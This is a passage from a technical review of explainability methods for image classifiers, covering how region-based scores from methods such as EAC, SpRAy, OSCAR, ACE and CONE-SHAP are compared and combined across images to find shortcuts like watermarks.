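| Method | Insertion, ImageNet | Insertion, COCO | Deletion, ImageNet | Deletion, COCO |
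|---|---|---|---|---|
| EAC | 83.4 | 83.4 | 23.8 | 16.6 |
| LIME | 76.6 | 79.0 | 25.3 | 17.3 |
| DeepLIFT | 75.2 | 78.2 | 25.3 | 17.0 |
| KernelSHAP | 64.5 | 54.6 | 26.6 | 20.1 |

EAC has the best result in every column, but its lead is clear only for insertion. Sun and colleagues calculate that lead over DeepLIFT, which they call the second-best method, although LIME has higher insertion results in their table. EAC leads DeepLIFT by 8.2 points on ImageNet and 5.2 on COCO, but it leads LIME by 6.8 and 4.4. For deletion, EAC beats the next-best method by only 1.5 points on ImageNet and 0.4 on COCO.

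The comparison changes the regions and the scoring at the same time, so it can't show which of them helped. A fairer test would give every method the same regions. Knab and colleagues came close to this when they compared EAC with LIME on 50 images, using Segment Anything for both and ResNet as the classifier. Hiding the explanation changed the prediction for 38 images with EAC and 27 with LIME. Showing only the explanation preserved the prediction for 35 images with EAC and 20 with LIME. EAC's explanations were also smaller, covering 11% of the image on average, compared with 25% for LIME. But when Knab and colleagues replaced the less relevant regions with a background, the classification stayed the same for only one image with EAC, compared with ten for LIME.

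The choice of regions also mattered. With LIME's scoring, hiding the explanation changed 27 predictions when the regions came from Segment Anything and 18 when they came from SLIC. Switching from SLIC to Segment Anything thus added nine changed predictions, and switching from LIME's scoring to EAC's added eleven. This split is rough, since the test used only 50 images and one type of network, but it suggests that superpixels weakened the baselines and that EAC's scoring also contributed to its advantage.

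Hasić's results raise a different doubt about the baselines. He used Monte Carlo sampling to estimate Shapley values for superpixels on ResNet-50 and got insertion results of 82.3 with Quickshift and 80.7 with SLIC. Those are close to EAC's 83.4 and far above the 64.5 that Sun and colleagues got when they used KernelSHAP to estimate the same values on superpixels. His deletion results, 24.2 and 23.8, are also about equal to EAC's. The setups probably differed, since on MobileNet-v2 his deletion result with Quickshift was 20.9 while EAC's was 6.0. Still, superpixels can clearly do much better than the KernelSHAP baseline suggests.

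Even a clear lead on such tests would leave some doubt about a method's fidelity. *Measuring the UnFaithfulness of Concept Based Explanations* (2026) reports that sanity checks have found fidelity problems in heatmap methods that did well on indirect measures, including tests that delete important pixels.

### The cost of the surrogate

Sun and colleagues also compared EAC's surrogate with two alternatives. One had the same structure but learned its own final layer, and the other was a plain linear model similar to LIME's.

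| Surrogate | Insertion, ImageNet | Insertion, COCO | Deletion, ImageNet | Deletion, COCO | Seconds per ImageNet image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier's final layer | 81.8 | 87.1 | 12.5 | 13.7 | 245 |
| Own final layer | 50.4 | 42.9 | 32.9 | 38.4 | 288 |
| Linear model | 78.1 | 74.9 | 14.1 | 14.4 | 36 |

(The times are from the insertion experiment. Some settings must have differed from the main comparison, where EAC's deletion result on ImageNet was 23.8.)

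The surrogate does much worse without its final layer. It could in principle have learned the same weights without that layer, so a single image probably didn't provide enough training examples. The linear model comes closer to EAC. On ImageNet it is within four points on insertion and two on deletion, and it takes about a seventh of the time. On COCO, the insertion gap is 12 points.

At 245 seconds per image, explaining 1,000 images takes about 68 hours, and all of PASCAL VOC would take four weeks. That wait matters little to someone explaining a single prediction, but an aggregated explanation needs hundreds or thousands of images. Using the real classifier with the same number of samples would have taken over 1,000 days for 1,000 images.

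However, a surrogate may not have been necessary. Hasić's Monte Carlo estimates took 25 seconds per image with Quickshift and 36 with SLIC, apparently without one. Sun and colleagues tried the real classifier with slightly fewer samples, but left it out of their comparison because it was much slower than the surrogates and its test results were much lower. Hasić's results suggest that they could have used far fewer samples.

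### The preference study

To test whether people understand EAC's explanations, Sun and colleagues randomly chose 100 images from each dataset and produced eight explanations per image, one with EAC and seven with competing methods. Six graduate students in relevant fields received about 15 minutes of training. For each image, three of them saw the eight explanations in shuffled order and chose the one they found most understandable. Each student judged 100 images in about 45 minutes, or about 27 seconds per image.

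At least two of the three students agreed on 184 of the 200 images. If they had chosen at random, they would have agreed on about 69. They chose EAC for 137 of those 184, or 74%. DeepLIFT came next with 13, six from ImageNet and seven from COCO. Sun and colleagues give the runner-up's total as seven, which appears to be the COCO figure alone.

The preference for EAC is strong even with so few participants, and one would expect it from how the explanations look. EAC usually shows a complete object on a blank background, while superpixel methods show fragments. For a picture of a train, EAC highlighted the train, and the other methods highlighted a few pixels, a fragment or the whole image.

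The students did not have to predict what the classifier would do, for example after someone erased the watermark or changed the background. A complete train is easy to understand whether or not the classifier used it. A method that ignored the classifier and always outlined the largest object might also do well in this study, even though it would hide any shortcut in the background. The result therefore supports presenting explanations with Segment Anything's regions, but it provides no evidence that the explanations are correct.

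### Faster successors

Hasic and Krivic (2025), in *Understanding Image Classification Prediction with Any Segment Explanation*, removed both the surrogate and the sampling. Their method, ASE, takes masks from Segment Anything and its successor SAM 2, and treats the uncovered pixels as an additional region. Evidence outside all the masks can therefore receive a score, which matters for finding shortcuts. ASE inserts each region alone into a blank image and measures how much the output rises, then deletes the region from the full image and measures how much the output falls. The region's score is the sum of the two changes.

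In the three-region example, the head would score $0.60+0.30=0.90$, the watermark $0.50+0.20=0.70$ and the grass $0+0.05=0.05$. ASE uses only the first and last terms of the Shapley calculation. It ranks the regions in the same order as their Shapley values here, but the rankings can differ. Suppose a classifier recognises a horse whenever any two of three regions are visible. No region is enough alone, and no single deletion changes the result, so ASE gives all three a score of 0, although each has a Shapley value of one third. Hasić acknowledges that ASE does not account for dependence between regions.

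On 10,000 ImageNet images, Hasić reports an average of 1.6 seconds per explanation for ASE and 60 seconds for EAC. On ResNet-50, ASE scores 91.1 on insertion (higher is better) and 9.0 on deletion (lower is better), compared with 83.4 and 23.8 for EAC. Across four networks, ASE does better in seven of the eight comparisons. The exception is deletion on MobileNet-v2, where EAC scores 6.0 and ASE 6.6, although Hasić describes ASE as the best in every comparison.

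Part of this improvement comes from how ASE scores regions. ASE measures the classifier's output after inserting or deleting each region alone, which is also what the insertion and deletion tests measure at their first step. It therefore picks its top region using the quantities that determine the start of both curves. This is a sensible way to find one influential region, but it makes a good test result weaker evidence that the remaining scores are right.

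CorrSHAP, which Hasić describes in the same paper, keeps Shapley values but considers fewer combinations of superpixels. It divides the image into superpixels, turns each into a list of numbers, and calculates how strongly every pair correlates. For each superpixel, it tries only combinations of the superpixels whose correlation with it exceeds a threshold. On ResNet-50 with Quickshift, its fastest version takes 0.46 seconds per image, compared with 25 seconds for ordinary Monte Carlo sampling. CorrSHAP's insertion score is 82.6, compared with 82.3 for sampling. Across all the networks and both kinds of superpixel, its score is at most 1.4 points lower than sampling's.

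The correlations depend on how the superpixels look, not on how the classifier uses them. A horse's head and a watermark don't look much alike, so CorrSHAP may never try them together, even if the classifier relies on the combination. The test results suggest that this limitation seldom changes the order much on ordinary photographs. Hasić did not test for shortcuts, so it is unclear whether the same holds for images that contain them.

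Rashid and colleagues' method, ShapBPT, chooses the final regions during scoring rather than beforehand. It first builds a tree by merging neighbouring pixels with similar colours into larger and larger regions, until one region covers the whole image. Scoring then starts with the whole image and repeatedly splits the region with the highest score, until the classifier has been run a set number of times, such as 100 or 1,000. The splits therefore become finest where the classifier is most sensitive, and a poor initial division matters less. The disadvantage for an aggregated explanation is that the regions depend on the scores. A watermark becomes a separate region only in images where the method has already found the area around it to be important.

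### Combining EAC scores across images

For each image, EAC produces a list of scored masks and a picture of the highest-scoring regions. The masks are unnamed, and the surrogate has no means of matching them across images. The third entry of its input may represent grass in one photograph and a car in the next, so EAC has to train $h$ again for each image.

The scores would also need adjusting before anyone could average them. An image's Shapley values add up to the difference between the output for the full image and the output with everything hidden, which varies between images. If the total is 0.90 for one horse photograph and 0.35 for another, a head that accounts for half of the total in both scores 0.45 in the first and about 0.18 in the second. Dividing each score by its image's total puts the images on a common scale. Rashid and colleagues do something similar in their tests, rescaling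 the outputs to between 0 and 1 so that all images have equal weight.

Adding up the scores of an object's parts only approximately corrects for differences in how finely Segment Anything divides the images. In the example, the head and the grass have scores of 0.475 and 0.05, which add up to 0.525. If the segmentation had merged them into one region, that region's Shapley value would have been 0.55, and the watermark's would have fallen from 0.375 to 0.35.

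Averaging the highest score from each image requires no matching of regions across images. The mean would show how far the classifier depends on a single region, but a mean of 0.5 would not show whether that region was always the horse's head or always the watermark.

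## Combining explanations by position in the image

To match regions by position, a program can give each pixel its region's score and then combine the scores across images, either pixel by pixel or in fixed blocks of the frame. The result is more meaningful the more often the same position shows the same thing.

### Averaging maps in aligned images

In medical imaging, a given pixel often shows the same relative position on the object in every picture. Engelmann, Storkey and Bernabeu (2021), in *Global explainability in aligned image modalities*, call such types of image aligned. They worked with wide-angle photographs of the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye. After they mirrored all the right eyes, the optic disc, a bright spot where blood vessels pass through the retina, appeared at about the same coordinates in every photograph. As a quick check of alignment, the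 disc is still visible in the average of 1,714 photographs.

For each disease $l$, they computed a Grad-CAM map $E_i^l$ for every image $i$ of an eye with that disease, and averaged the maps pixel by pixel:

$$E^l=\frac{1}{n(l)}\sum_{i=1}^{n(l)}\hat p_i(l)\,E_i^l$$

Here $n(l)$ is the number of these images and $\hat p_i(l)$ is the probability the classifier gave to the disease. The weighting reduces the influence of images in which the classifier missed the disease, because their maps are mostly noise. The overall map for $L$ diseases is a plain average, so that rare diseases count as much as common ones:

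$$E^{\text{overall}}=\frac{1}{L}\sum_{l}E^l$$

In practice, the diseases don't count quite equally in the overall map. The first formula divides by the number of images rather than by the sum of the weights, so a disease that the classifier recognises with less confidence gets a fainter map and contributes less.

Engelmann and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 network to detect three diseases, using a public collection of 13,047 retinal images. The network's AUC, the chance that it scores a random image with the disease above a random image without it, was 0.92 for glaucoma, 0.93 for diabetic retinopathy and 0.98 for retinal detachment. The averaged maps mostly agree with medical knowledge. Glaucoma damages the optic nerve, and its map peaks around the optic disc. The map for retinal detachment peaks in the upper outer part of the retina, where detachments are more common. However, this map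 also highlights the bottom right corner of the frame, which lies outside the retina.

To check whether the classifier depends on the highlighted places, Engelmann and colleagues erase and restore parts of the images, a procedure they call Progressive Erasing Plus Progressive Restoration (PEPPR). They erase the same pixels from every image, beginning with the least important 5% of the overall map and continuing in steps of 5% until nothing is left. Then they start with blank images and restore the pixels from least to most important. They replace missing pixels with random noise because the network's training had included images with noisy patches. At each step they measure the AUC for each disease without retraining the network.

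Erasing half of the image hardly affected the results, and for glaucoma the most important 5% of the pixels gave an AUC above 0.8. Restoring only the least important 5% gave AUCs of 0.6 to 0.7, although these pixels show no retina and should therefore be no better than guessing. Engelmann and colleagues suspect an artefact in the data, and add that the network performs well without those pixels. Because the averaged map ranked them last, a reviewer who looked only at the map would have had no reason to suspect a problem there.

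The mean can also be the same for a region that matters a little in every image and a region with a single important spot whose position varies between images. Engelmann and colleagues suggest mapping the variance as well.

### Averaging the four photographs

The four horse photographs from the earlier example are not aligned. Suppose that the heads are near the centre, any grass runs along the bottom and any sky along the top, and that places without a scored region count as zero. The scores at five places are then:

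| Place | Image 1 | Image 2 | Image 3 | Image 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top left | 0 | 0 | 0.05 | 0 | 0.0125 |
| Top right | 0 | 0 | 0.35 | 0 | 0.0875 |
| Centre | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.425 |
| Bottom left | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| Bottom right | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.175 |

In image 3, the watermark at the top right has the same score as the head, but the average score there is only 0.0875. The watermark in image 1 is averaged with the grass in images 2 and 4. If image 1 had grass in that corner, as it does along the rest of its lower edge, the average would have been 0.175, so the watermark adds only 0.025. Someone looking at the averaged map would conclude that the classifier relies on the head and somewhat on the grass.

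Averaging did reveal the tag in PASCAL VOC, even though those photographs aren't aligned either. Lapuschkin and colleagues show that the Fisher vector classifier's average map for horses is brightest along the bottom and in the bottom left corner, where the tags are. For boats it is brightest at the bottom, where there is usually water. The classifier's design probably contributed to this. It divides each picture into eight overlapping areas and computes separate features for each, so it can easily learn that a pattern matters in only one part of the frame.

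### Clustering whole maps with SpRAy

Instead of averaging the maps of a class, Spectral Relevance Analysis (SpRAy), the method with which Lapuschkin and colleagues found the blue aeroplane borders, sorts them into groups before anyone looks at them. It works as follows:

1. **Downsizing.** After computing a saliency map for each image, SpRAy lays a 20×20 grid over it and adds up the values in each cell. Every map becomes a list of 400 numbers, whatever the size of the photograph. Grids from 5×5 to 50×50 gave similar results.
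2. **Similarity graph.** SpRAy links two maps if either is among the $k$ nearest neighbours of the other, with $k=\log n$ for $n$ maps. The matrix $W$ has $w_{ij}=1$ for linked maps and 0 for all others.
3. **Eigenvalues.** It computes the graph Laplacian $L=D-W$, where the diagonal matrix $D$ holds each map's number of links, and finds the eigenvalues of $L$. (In their experiments, Lapuschkin and colleagues used a normalised version, which makes classes of different sizes comparable.)
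4. **Clusters.** The number of eigenvalues near zero suggests how many groups there are. K-means or a similar algorithm then assigns each map to a group, using the matching eigenvectors as coordinates.
5. **Inspection.** A person looks at maps and photographs from each group and works out what they have in common.

The eigenvalues can count groups because of the following identity. Give each map $i$ any number $v_i$. Then

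$$v^\top L v=\frac{1}{2}\sum_{i,j}w_{ij}(v_i-v_j)^2$$

The sum is zero only if any two linked maps have the same number. In a connected graph, this means that all the maps have the same number. A graph in three separate pieces can have a different number for each piece, and $L$ then has three eigenvalues equal to zero. Real groups usually have a few links between them, so the first few eigenvalues are small but not all zero. A sudden jump from these to the next eigenvalue, called an eigengap, is a sign of distinct groups.

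For the Fisher vector classifier's horse maps, the eigenvalues jump after the third and again after the fourth. Lapuschkin and colleagues identified four groups: horses with riders; hurdles and other show-jumping scenery; tags in portrait photographs; and tags in landscape photographs. The neural network's maps for the same class formed a single group. SpRAy found the tag shortcut but split it into two strategies, probably because shrinking photographs of different shapes to the same square puts the tag in different grid cells.

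A reviewer can also use the eigenvalues to decide which classes to inspect first. When Lapuschkin and colleagues sorted the 20 classes by their second-smallest eigenvalue, "horse" came first for the Fisher vector classifier.

Changing the images and measuring the effect gives much stronger evidence than a group of similar maps, which only suggests what to test. The researchers checked the group for aeroplanes by changing how they padded the images. The original software had copied the edge pixels outwards. Filling the border with random noise lowered the network's output for "aeroplane" the most, while filling it with sky blue lowered the output far less than random colours did.

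In the four-photograph example, SpRAy would do no better than averaging. With so few maps, a graded similarity is more practical than counting neighbours. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, give a common choice:

$$s_{ij}=\exp\left(-\frac{\lVert h_i-h_j\rVert^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

where $h_i$ is the list of numbers for map $i$. With the five places in the table and $\sigma=0.1$, the similarity is 0.69 between images 1 and 2, 0.47 between 1 and 4, and 0.88 between 2 and 4. Image 3 has a similarity below 0.00001 to each of the others. The eigenvalues are 0, almost 0, 1.69 and 2.40, so there are two groups. One contains image 3 alone. The other puts image 1, which has a watermark, together with the two photographs that have none.

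### Independent tests of SpRAy

The original SpRAy also required human judgement before its last step. *Finding and Removing Clever Hans* (2019) describes how Lapuschkin and colleagues determined the number of groups by inspecting the eigenvalues manually. The paper extends the method by plotting the eigenvector coordinates in two dimensions with t-SNE or UMAP, algorithms designed to keep similar items close together.

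Delzer and Bender relied heavily on such plots when they used SpRAy to label which images contain a known shortcut. They tested nine versions of five datasets, most of them with 1,000 images, and got usable labels for every group in five of the nine. Automatic clustering almost never worked, so they outlined the clusters by hand after extensive tuning. They doubt that someone who did not already know the shortcut could have reproduced the result.

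SpRAy did best when the shortcut was the brightness of a plain background. It did much worse on photographs of faces with a watermark in the lower right corner. The watermark was usually bold if the person was smiling and faint if not, but ten non-smiling faces had a bold one. SpRAy assigned 30 images to that group, and only six of them belonged there. When the task was to classify hair colour and the shortcut was the person's gender, the images tended to group by background colour instead.

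This watermark was always in the same corner, so movement cannot explain the result. Delzer and Bender point to its continuously varying opacity and to the small size of the minority groups, which made up 2% of their class. By comparison, the PASCAL VOC tag was on a fifth of the horse photographs. They also usually applied SpRAy to scores from deep inside the network instead of pixel maps. Those scores can separate features that overlap in the picture, such as background texture and an overall colour tint, but they make the grouping depend less on position and more on appearance.

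### Digits in four corners

Hinns and Martens tested the effect of position more directly. They placed each of a set of handwritten digits from the standard MNIST dataset in one of four corners and ran SpRAy, which grouped the digits by corner rather than by shape. The same paper introduces counterfactual frequency tables, which count how often editing a named region changes the prediction.

The result is a single scatter plot, with no figure for how closely the groups match the corners. It is nevertheless what one would expect from the way SpRAy compares pixel maps. For two maps $a$ and $b$,

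$$\lVert a-b\rVert^2=\lVert a\rVert^2+\lVert b\rVert^2-2\,a\cdot b$$

If the highlighted areas are in different corners, they have no cells in common and $a\cdot b=0$. A 3 at the top left and an identical 3 at the bottom right are therefore as far apart as two positive maps of that strength can be. A 3 and an 8 in the same corner are closer because they share many highlighted cells. For the same reason, a watermark that changes position between images would end up split across several groups, or hard to distinguish from the other features the classifier uses in each corner.

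### Comparing rank profiles with OSCAR

SpRAy searches for unknown patterns. Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues (2025), in *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations*, instead start with a suspicion, for example that a classifier for lung disease relies on the patient's sex. Their method, OSCAR, compares three models:

- the test model, which is the classifier under examination
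- an attribute model, which they train to predict the suspected attribute, such as sex
- a baseline model, which they train for the same task as the test model, but on data in which the attribute and the label are roughly unrelated

OSCAR divides the frame into blocks that are the same for every image. The blocks can be cells of a regular grid, regions of an anatomical atlas, or superpixels found by running SLIC once on an average of the edges in all the test images. For each model and image, OSCAR averages the saliency map within each block and ranks the blocks, with 1 as the most important. Ranking removes differences in scale between images. The model's rank profile $R$ contains each block's median rank over all the images.

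The test and attribute profiles may agree simply because both models look at the middle of the picture. OSCAR therefore fits a straight line that predicts each profile from the baseline profile and keeps the residuals, the part that the line does not explain:

$$e^{\text{test}}=R^{\text{test}}-(a+b\,R^{\text{base}}),\qquad e^{\text{attr}}=R^{\text{attr}}-(a'+b'\,R^{\text{base}})$$

The partial correlation is the correlation between these two sets of residuals. A high value means that where the test model departs from the baseline, it tends to favour the same blocks as the attribute model. To estimate how easily this could happen by chance, Achara and colleagues shuffle the blocks 10,000 times and recompute the correlation each time. They also resample the images 10,000 times to get a confidence interval.

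The shuffling test is probably too lenient. It treats the blocks as interchangeable, but neighbouring blocks in a heatmap tend to have similar values. For a 224×224-pixel image, Grad-CAM gets only 7×7 values from ResNet-50's last layers and stretches them over the whole image. Two smooth maps can resemble each other by chance far more easily than two shuffled ones.

Achara and colleagues built strong shortcuts into the training data for their main experiments. The face and X-ray training sets had 4,975 images of each common combination, such as blond women, and 25 of each rare one, such as blond men. The ranges below cover different grids and superpixels.

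| Images | Label | Attribute | Partial correlation, ResNet-50 | Partial correlation, InceptionV3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA faces | blond hair | gender | 0.96–0.97 | 0.85–0.86 |
| CheXpert chest X-rays | fluid around the lungs | sex | 0.90–0.92 | 0.76–0.80 |
| ADNI brain scans | Alzheimer's disease | sex | 0.89 | not tested |

To check whether every classifier would produce high values, Achara and colleagues raised the number of images of each rare combination from 25 to as many as 2,000. The partial correlation fell towards zero for the X-rays and became negative for the faces. Checking whether the network's internal features encode gender would have been less informative, because a simple classifier could predict gender from the features of the biased ResNet-50 with an AUC of 0.98 and from those of the balanced one with an AUC of 0.97.

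Each block's contribution to the partial correlation gives a map of the suspected shortcut. For the faces, the map highlights the lower part of the face. Achara and colleagues used such maps to strengthen or weaken the network's features by location, after tuning the size of the adjustment on part of the balanced test set. On faces, ResNet-50's accuracy on its worst combination of hair colour and gender rose from 20.8% to 74.8%. Maps with the same values in the wrong places left it at 21.1% on average, so the locations mattered. InceptionV3 improved less, from 17.2% to 38.0%. On X-rays, one network improved by about four points and the other got slightly worse.

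OSCAR can only test for an attribute that someone has labelled in the training images. The median is less sensitive than the mean to features that occur in a minority of images. In the four photographs, the top right corner ties for last place in images 1, 2 and 4 and for first place in image 3. Its median rank is therefore last, the same as the empty-looking top left corner's, so the median ranks no longer show the watermark. They could also fail to show a tag that appears on a fifth of the horses.

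### When position is a sound rule

Matching by position is reasonable if the object is in about the same place in each image. This is true of retinal photographs after mirroring and of brain scans after registration, which warps each scan to fit a common template. It is roughly true of chest X-rays and tightly cropped faces. OSCAR assumes this alignment, and Achara and colleagues have not yet measured how quickly the correlations deteriorate as alignment worsens. In unaligned photographs, position can still work for a feature that stays in one part of the frame, such as the PASCAL VOC tags or the padding around the aeroplanes.

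Aligning the images does not help if the evidence appears in different places within the object. Fluid around the lungs has no fixed location, and Achara and colleagues suggest this is one reason their correction helped so little with the X-rays.

Engelmann and colleagues propose aligning ordinary photographs by detecting each object and cropping the picture to it before classification. For horses, this would bring the heads and legs into more comparable positions, but it would also cut off the corners of the photographs, where most of the watermarks are.

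## Combining explanations by grouping similar-looking regions

Matching regions by position fails when a watermark moves around the frame, but the watermarked regions still look much alike, so a program can match them by appearance. It passes each region through a neural network and records the output of one internal layer, a list of numbers called the region's feature vector. Regions that the network processes similarly have similar vectors, so a clustering algorithm can group the vectors, and each group serves as a concept. The correspondence $c(i,j)$ is then the number of the cluster that contains region $j$ of image $i$. If cluster 7 contains only wheels, the program can average its region scores without anyone having to identify them as wheels.

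### ACE

*Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations* (Ghorbani et al., 2019) introduced this approach with a method called ACE. For each class, ACE takes 50 images and segments each one three times with SLIC, into 15, 50 and 80 superpixels. It enlarges every superpixel to the classifier's input size, fills the rest with grey, and takes its feature vector from a late layer of the classifier being explained. ACE then groups the vectors into 25 clusters with k-means and keeps the 40 regions closest to each cluster's centre.

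ACE scores whole concepts rather than individual regions. Its score, an existing measure called TCAV, is the share of the class's images whose class score rises when their features move slightly in the direction of the concept. For ImageNet's "basketball" class, the most important concept was the players' jerseys rather than the ball. Ghorbani and colleagues inspected 50 training images and found a jersey in 48.

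People found the groups coherent. Thirty participants correctly picked the odd one out of six images 99% of the time for ACE's concepts and 97% of the time for hand-labelled concepts. They agreed less on what the concepts were, with an average of 56% describing a concept using the most common word or a synonym of it.

ACE also discards rare clusters. It keeps a cluster only if its regions come from more than half of the images, if they come from more than a quarter of the images and number more than 50, or if they number more than 100. Copyright tags appeared on about a fifth of the horse photographs in PASCAL VOC, so about 10 of ACE's 50 images would have one. A cluster containing only tags would fail the first two conditions, and it would need more than ten superpixels per tag to meet the third. ACE would therefore probably have discarded the horse shortcut.

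### CONE-SHAP

In *Instance-wise or Class-wise?*, Li, Kuang and colleagues (2021) kept ACE's superpixels and k-means, with 20 clusters instead of 25, but scored every region within its own image before combining the scores. Their method, CONE-SHAP, approximates a region's Shapley value by considering only its neighbours, which are the regions that touch it and the regions of the same image in the same cluster.

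Let $v(S)$ be the drop in the class's raw score, before its conversion to a probability, when the regions in $S$ are hidden and everything else stays visible. CONE-SHAP draws a small group of $m$ regions from the neighbourhood of region $i$, with $i$ among them, and calculates

$$\hat\phi_i=\frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=0}^{m-1}\frac{1}{\binom{m-1}{k}}\sum_{|S|=k}\big[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\big]$$

where $S$ runs over the sets of $k$ other regions in the group. Li and colleagues use groups of five and draw one group per region, since drawing two or three hardly changed the results. The score of concept $C_g$ for the whole class is the average over its regions in all the images:

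$$SC_g=\frac{1}{|C_g|}\sum_{r\in C_g}\hat\phi_r$$

An alternative would be to compute EAC scores for each image, then cluster the regions and average the scores in each cluster. The clusters would then have no influence on the region scores. CONE-SHAP also ends by averaging the scores in each cluster, but it uses the clusters earlier to help determine which regions are neighbours, so a clustering error can change the region scores as well as the averages.

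CONE-SHAP also leaves most of the image visible, whereas EAC tries everything from a blank image to a full one. This matters when a classifier has more than one sufficient reason for its answer. Take the earlier photograph of a head, a watermark and some grass, and suppose the watermark touches only the grass. Hiding the watermark lowers the output by 0.20 if the grass is visible and by 0.25 if it is hidden, so its score would be 0.225. Its full Shapley value was 0.375, because that calculation also hides the head. (Using raw scores instead of probabilities, as CONE-SHAP does, probably makes such differences smaller.)

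The class average also falls when SLIC cuts an object into several low-scoring pieces. Li and colleagues avoid this problem when they explain a single image by adding up the scores of a concept's regions, but they do not avoid it in the class score.

The test of the concept rankings used 20 ImageNet classes and Inception-V3. The table gives the classifier's accuracy, in percent, with the five highest-scoring concepts removed from the images and with only those five added.

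| Scoring method | Top five removed | Only top five added |
|---|---|---|
| ACE | 17.9 | 48.6 |
| Hiding one region at a time | 8.4 | 61.4 |
| Shapley values from Monte Carlo sampling | 5.9 | 63.4 |
| CONE-SHAP without same-cluster neighbours | 4.9 | 66.4 |
| CONE-SHAP | 4.7 | 67.8 |

Most of the improvement over ACE comes simply from scoring regions in their own images. Even hiding one region at a time, a crude method, closes more than half the gap between ACE and CONE-SHAP. The Monte Carlo row is the closest to pooling EAC scores by cluster, and CONE-SHAP beats it by only 1.2 points in one test and 4.4 in the other. Letting the clusters influence the region scores contributes 0.1 and 1.4 points, respectively.

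Li and colleagues also checked the sizes of the scores, which insertion and deletion tests don't evaluate. For the top five concepts, they correlated the scores with the average effect of removing each concept. The correlation was 0.95 for CONE-SHAP, 0.93 for Monte Carlo sampling and 0.45 for ACE. This is encouraging, but each correlation uses only five concepts, and hiding one region at a time also reached 0.92. The methods that did well all calculate their scores by removing regions, so checking them against the effect of removal partly repeats the same calculation.

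### Concepts as subspaces

An average over a cluster does not show how much of the classifier's reasoning the clusters miss. Vielhaben, Blücher and Strodthoff (2023) raise this objection to ACE in *Multi-dimensional concept discovery (MCD)*, because ACE's filters discard regions and clusters without measuring how much of that reasoning is lost. They also object that enlarging superpixels and surrounding them with grey produces images unlike any the network has seen.

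Their method, MCD, clusters feature vectors instead of cutting out regions. The last layers of a convolutional network such as ResNet-50 describe the image as a coarse grid, with one of these vectors at each position. MCD represents each cluster by a subspace, which consists of every combination of a few basic directions. A single direction may be too narrow for one concept. For example, a horse's head may activate different features when seen from the front and from the side, and a subspace can include both and everything in between.

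MCD can calculate exactly how much each concept contributes to a class score, but its concepts are hard to understand. They appear as blurred blocks that follow the grid rather than the outlines of objects. *Towards Human Understandable Multi Dimensional Concept Discovery*, by Grobrügge, Kühl and colleagues, therefore applies MCD's calculation to regions from Segment Anything. The combined method, HU-MCD, works as follows:

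1. **Regions.** It runs Segment Anything on 400 training images of a class and keeps each image's finest division into masks, ignoring masks that cover less than 1% of the image.
2. **Features.** It passes each region through the classifier, hides the rest of the image inside the network's layers, and takes the feature vector from the last hidden layer.
3. **Clusters.** It groups the vectors with sparse subspace clustering. The number of clusters is the average number of regions per image.
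4. **Subspaces.** Principal component analysis finds the main directions in each cluster. These directions are the basis of the concept's subspace.
5. **Assignment.** It assigns each region of a new image to the concept that is most strongly present in its feature vector, or to none if the vector fits none of them.

The 1% limit removes clutter but can also remove shortcuts. In a 640 by 480 pixel photograph, it excludes any region smaller than 3,072 pixels. The copyright tag in the DSEG-LIME example is 60 by 8 pixels, or 480 in total, so it would not be in any cluster.

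### Hiding the background inside the network

Balasubramanian and Feizi (2022) developed layer masking, the technique used in step 2, in *Towards Improved Input Masking for Convolutional Neural Networks*. When part of an image is masked, convolutional networks react to whatever fills the masked area as well as to what remains of the image. For example, blacking out random squares of a photograph makes a ResNet more likely to classify it as a maze or a crossword.

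Each output of a convolutional layer depends on a small window of the layer below. Layer masking sends the mask through the network along with the image. Before each layer, it clears the hidden positions and then refills those along the edge of the region with the average of their visible neighbours. Without this padding, the layer would respond to the abrupt edge. After the layer, a position counts as visible if anything in its window was visible. For a layer $g$, an input $x$ and a mask $m$, the masked version is

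$$g_{\text{masked}}(x,m)=\big(g(\mathrm{Pad}(x,m)),\ \mathrm{MaxPool}(m)\big)$$

where $\mathrm{Pad}$ does the clearing and refilling and $\mathrm{MaxPool}$ updates the mask. Near the end, the network averages its features over the whole grid, and layer masking divides the result by the visible share. If a region occupies 4 of 49 grid positions, an ordinary average would shrink its features to about a twelfth of their strength. The correction makes the vectors of small and large regions comparable, which is essential for clustering them.

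ResNet-50 still classified more than 70% of ImageNet pictures correctly when random squares making up half of each picture were missing. Black or grey squares reduced its accuracy much faster.

Grobrügge and colleagues changed the technique because the padding can erase the shape of a small region. For example, a precisely masked tyre might become a uniform patch. They apply the first layer to the whole image and start masking after it, so a thin strip of the surroundings influences each region's features. They slightly shrink masks that cover more than a quarter of the image, because otherwise the strip around a background region would reveal the outline of the object in front of it. They describe this as a practical compromise.

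### Sparse subspace clustering

K-means groups vectors that are close together. Sparse subspace clustering groups vectors that one can build from each other. It writes each vector as a combination of as few others as possible,

$$\phi_i\approx\sum_{j\neq i}a_{ij}\,\phi_j$$

and links two vectors if one appears in the other's combination. Spectral clustering, which SpRAy also uses, then finds the groups in the resulting graph.

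K-means and sparse subspace clustering can produce quite different groups. Given the vectors (1, 0), (5, 0) and (0, 1), k-means with two clusters would group (1, 0) with (0, 1) because they are closest. Sparse subspace clustering groups (1, 0) with (5, 0) because the second is five times the first. Those two vectors could come from a faint and a clear view of the same thing.

Vielhaben and colleagues compared this technique with others inside MCD. They counted the concepts each technique needed to cover half of a class's weight vector, the list of numbers the final layer uses to turn features into the class score. They averaged the counts over ten ImageNet classes, using a ResNet-50 with 2,048 features.

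| Technique | Concepts needed | Directions per concept |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse subspace clustering | 4.8 | 44.2 |
| K-means | 2.7 | 74.7 |
| Principal components, no clustering | 146.7 | 1 |

K-means needs the fewest concepts, but they are so broad that Vielhaben and colleagues found them hard to tell apart. Removing concepts found by sparse subspace clustering from the images lowered accuracy faster than removing those found by k-means or ACE. Principal components have to be at right angles to each other, and only the first mattered for the classification. They did not separate a golden retriever's head from its fur, whereas sparse subspace clustering did.

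### Splitting a class score into concepts

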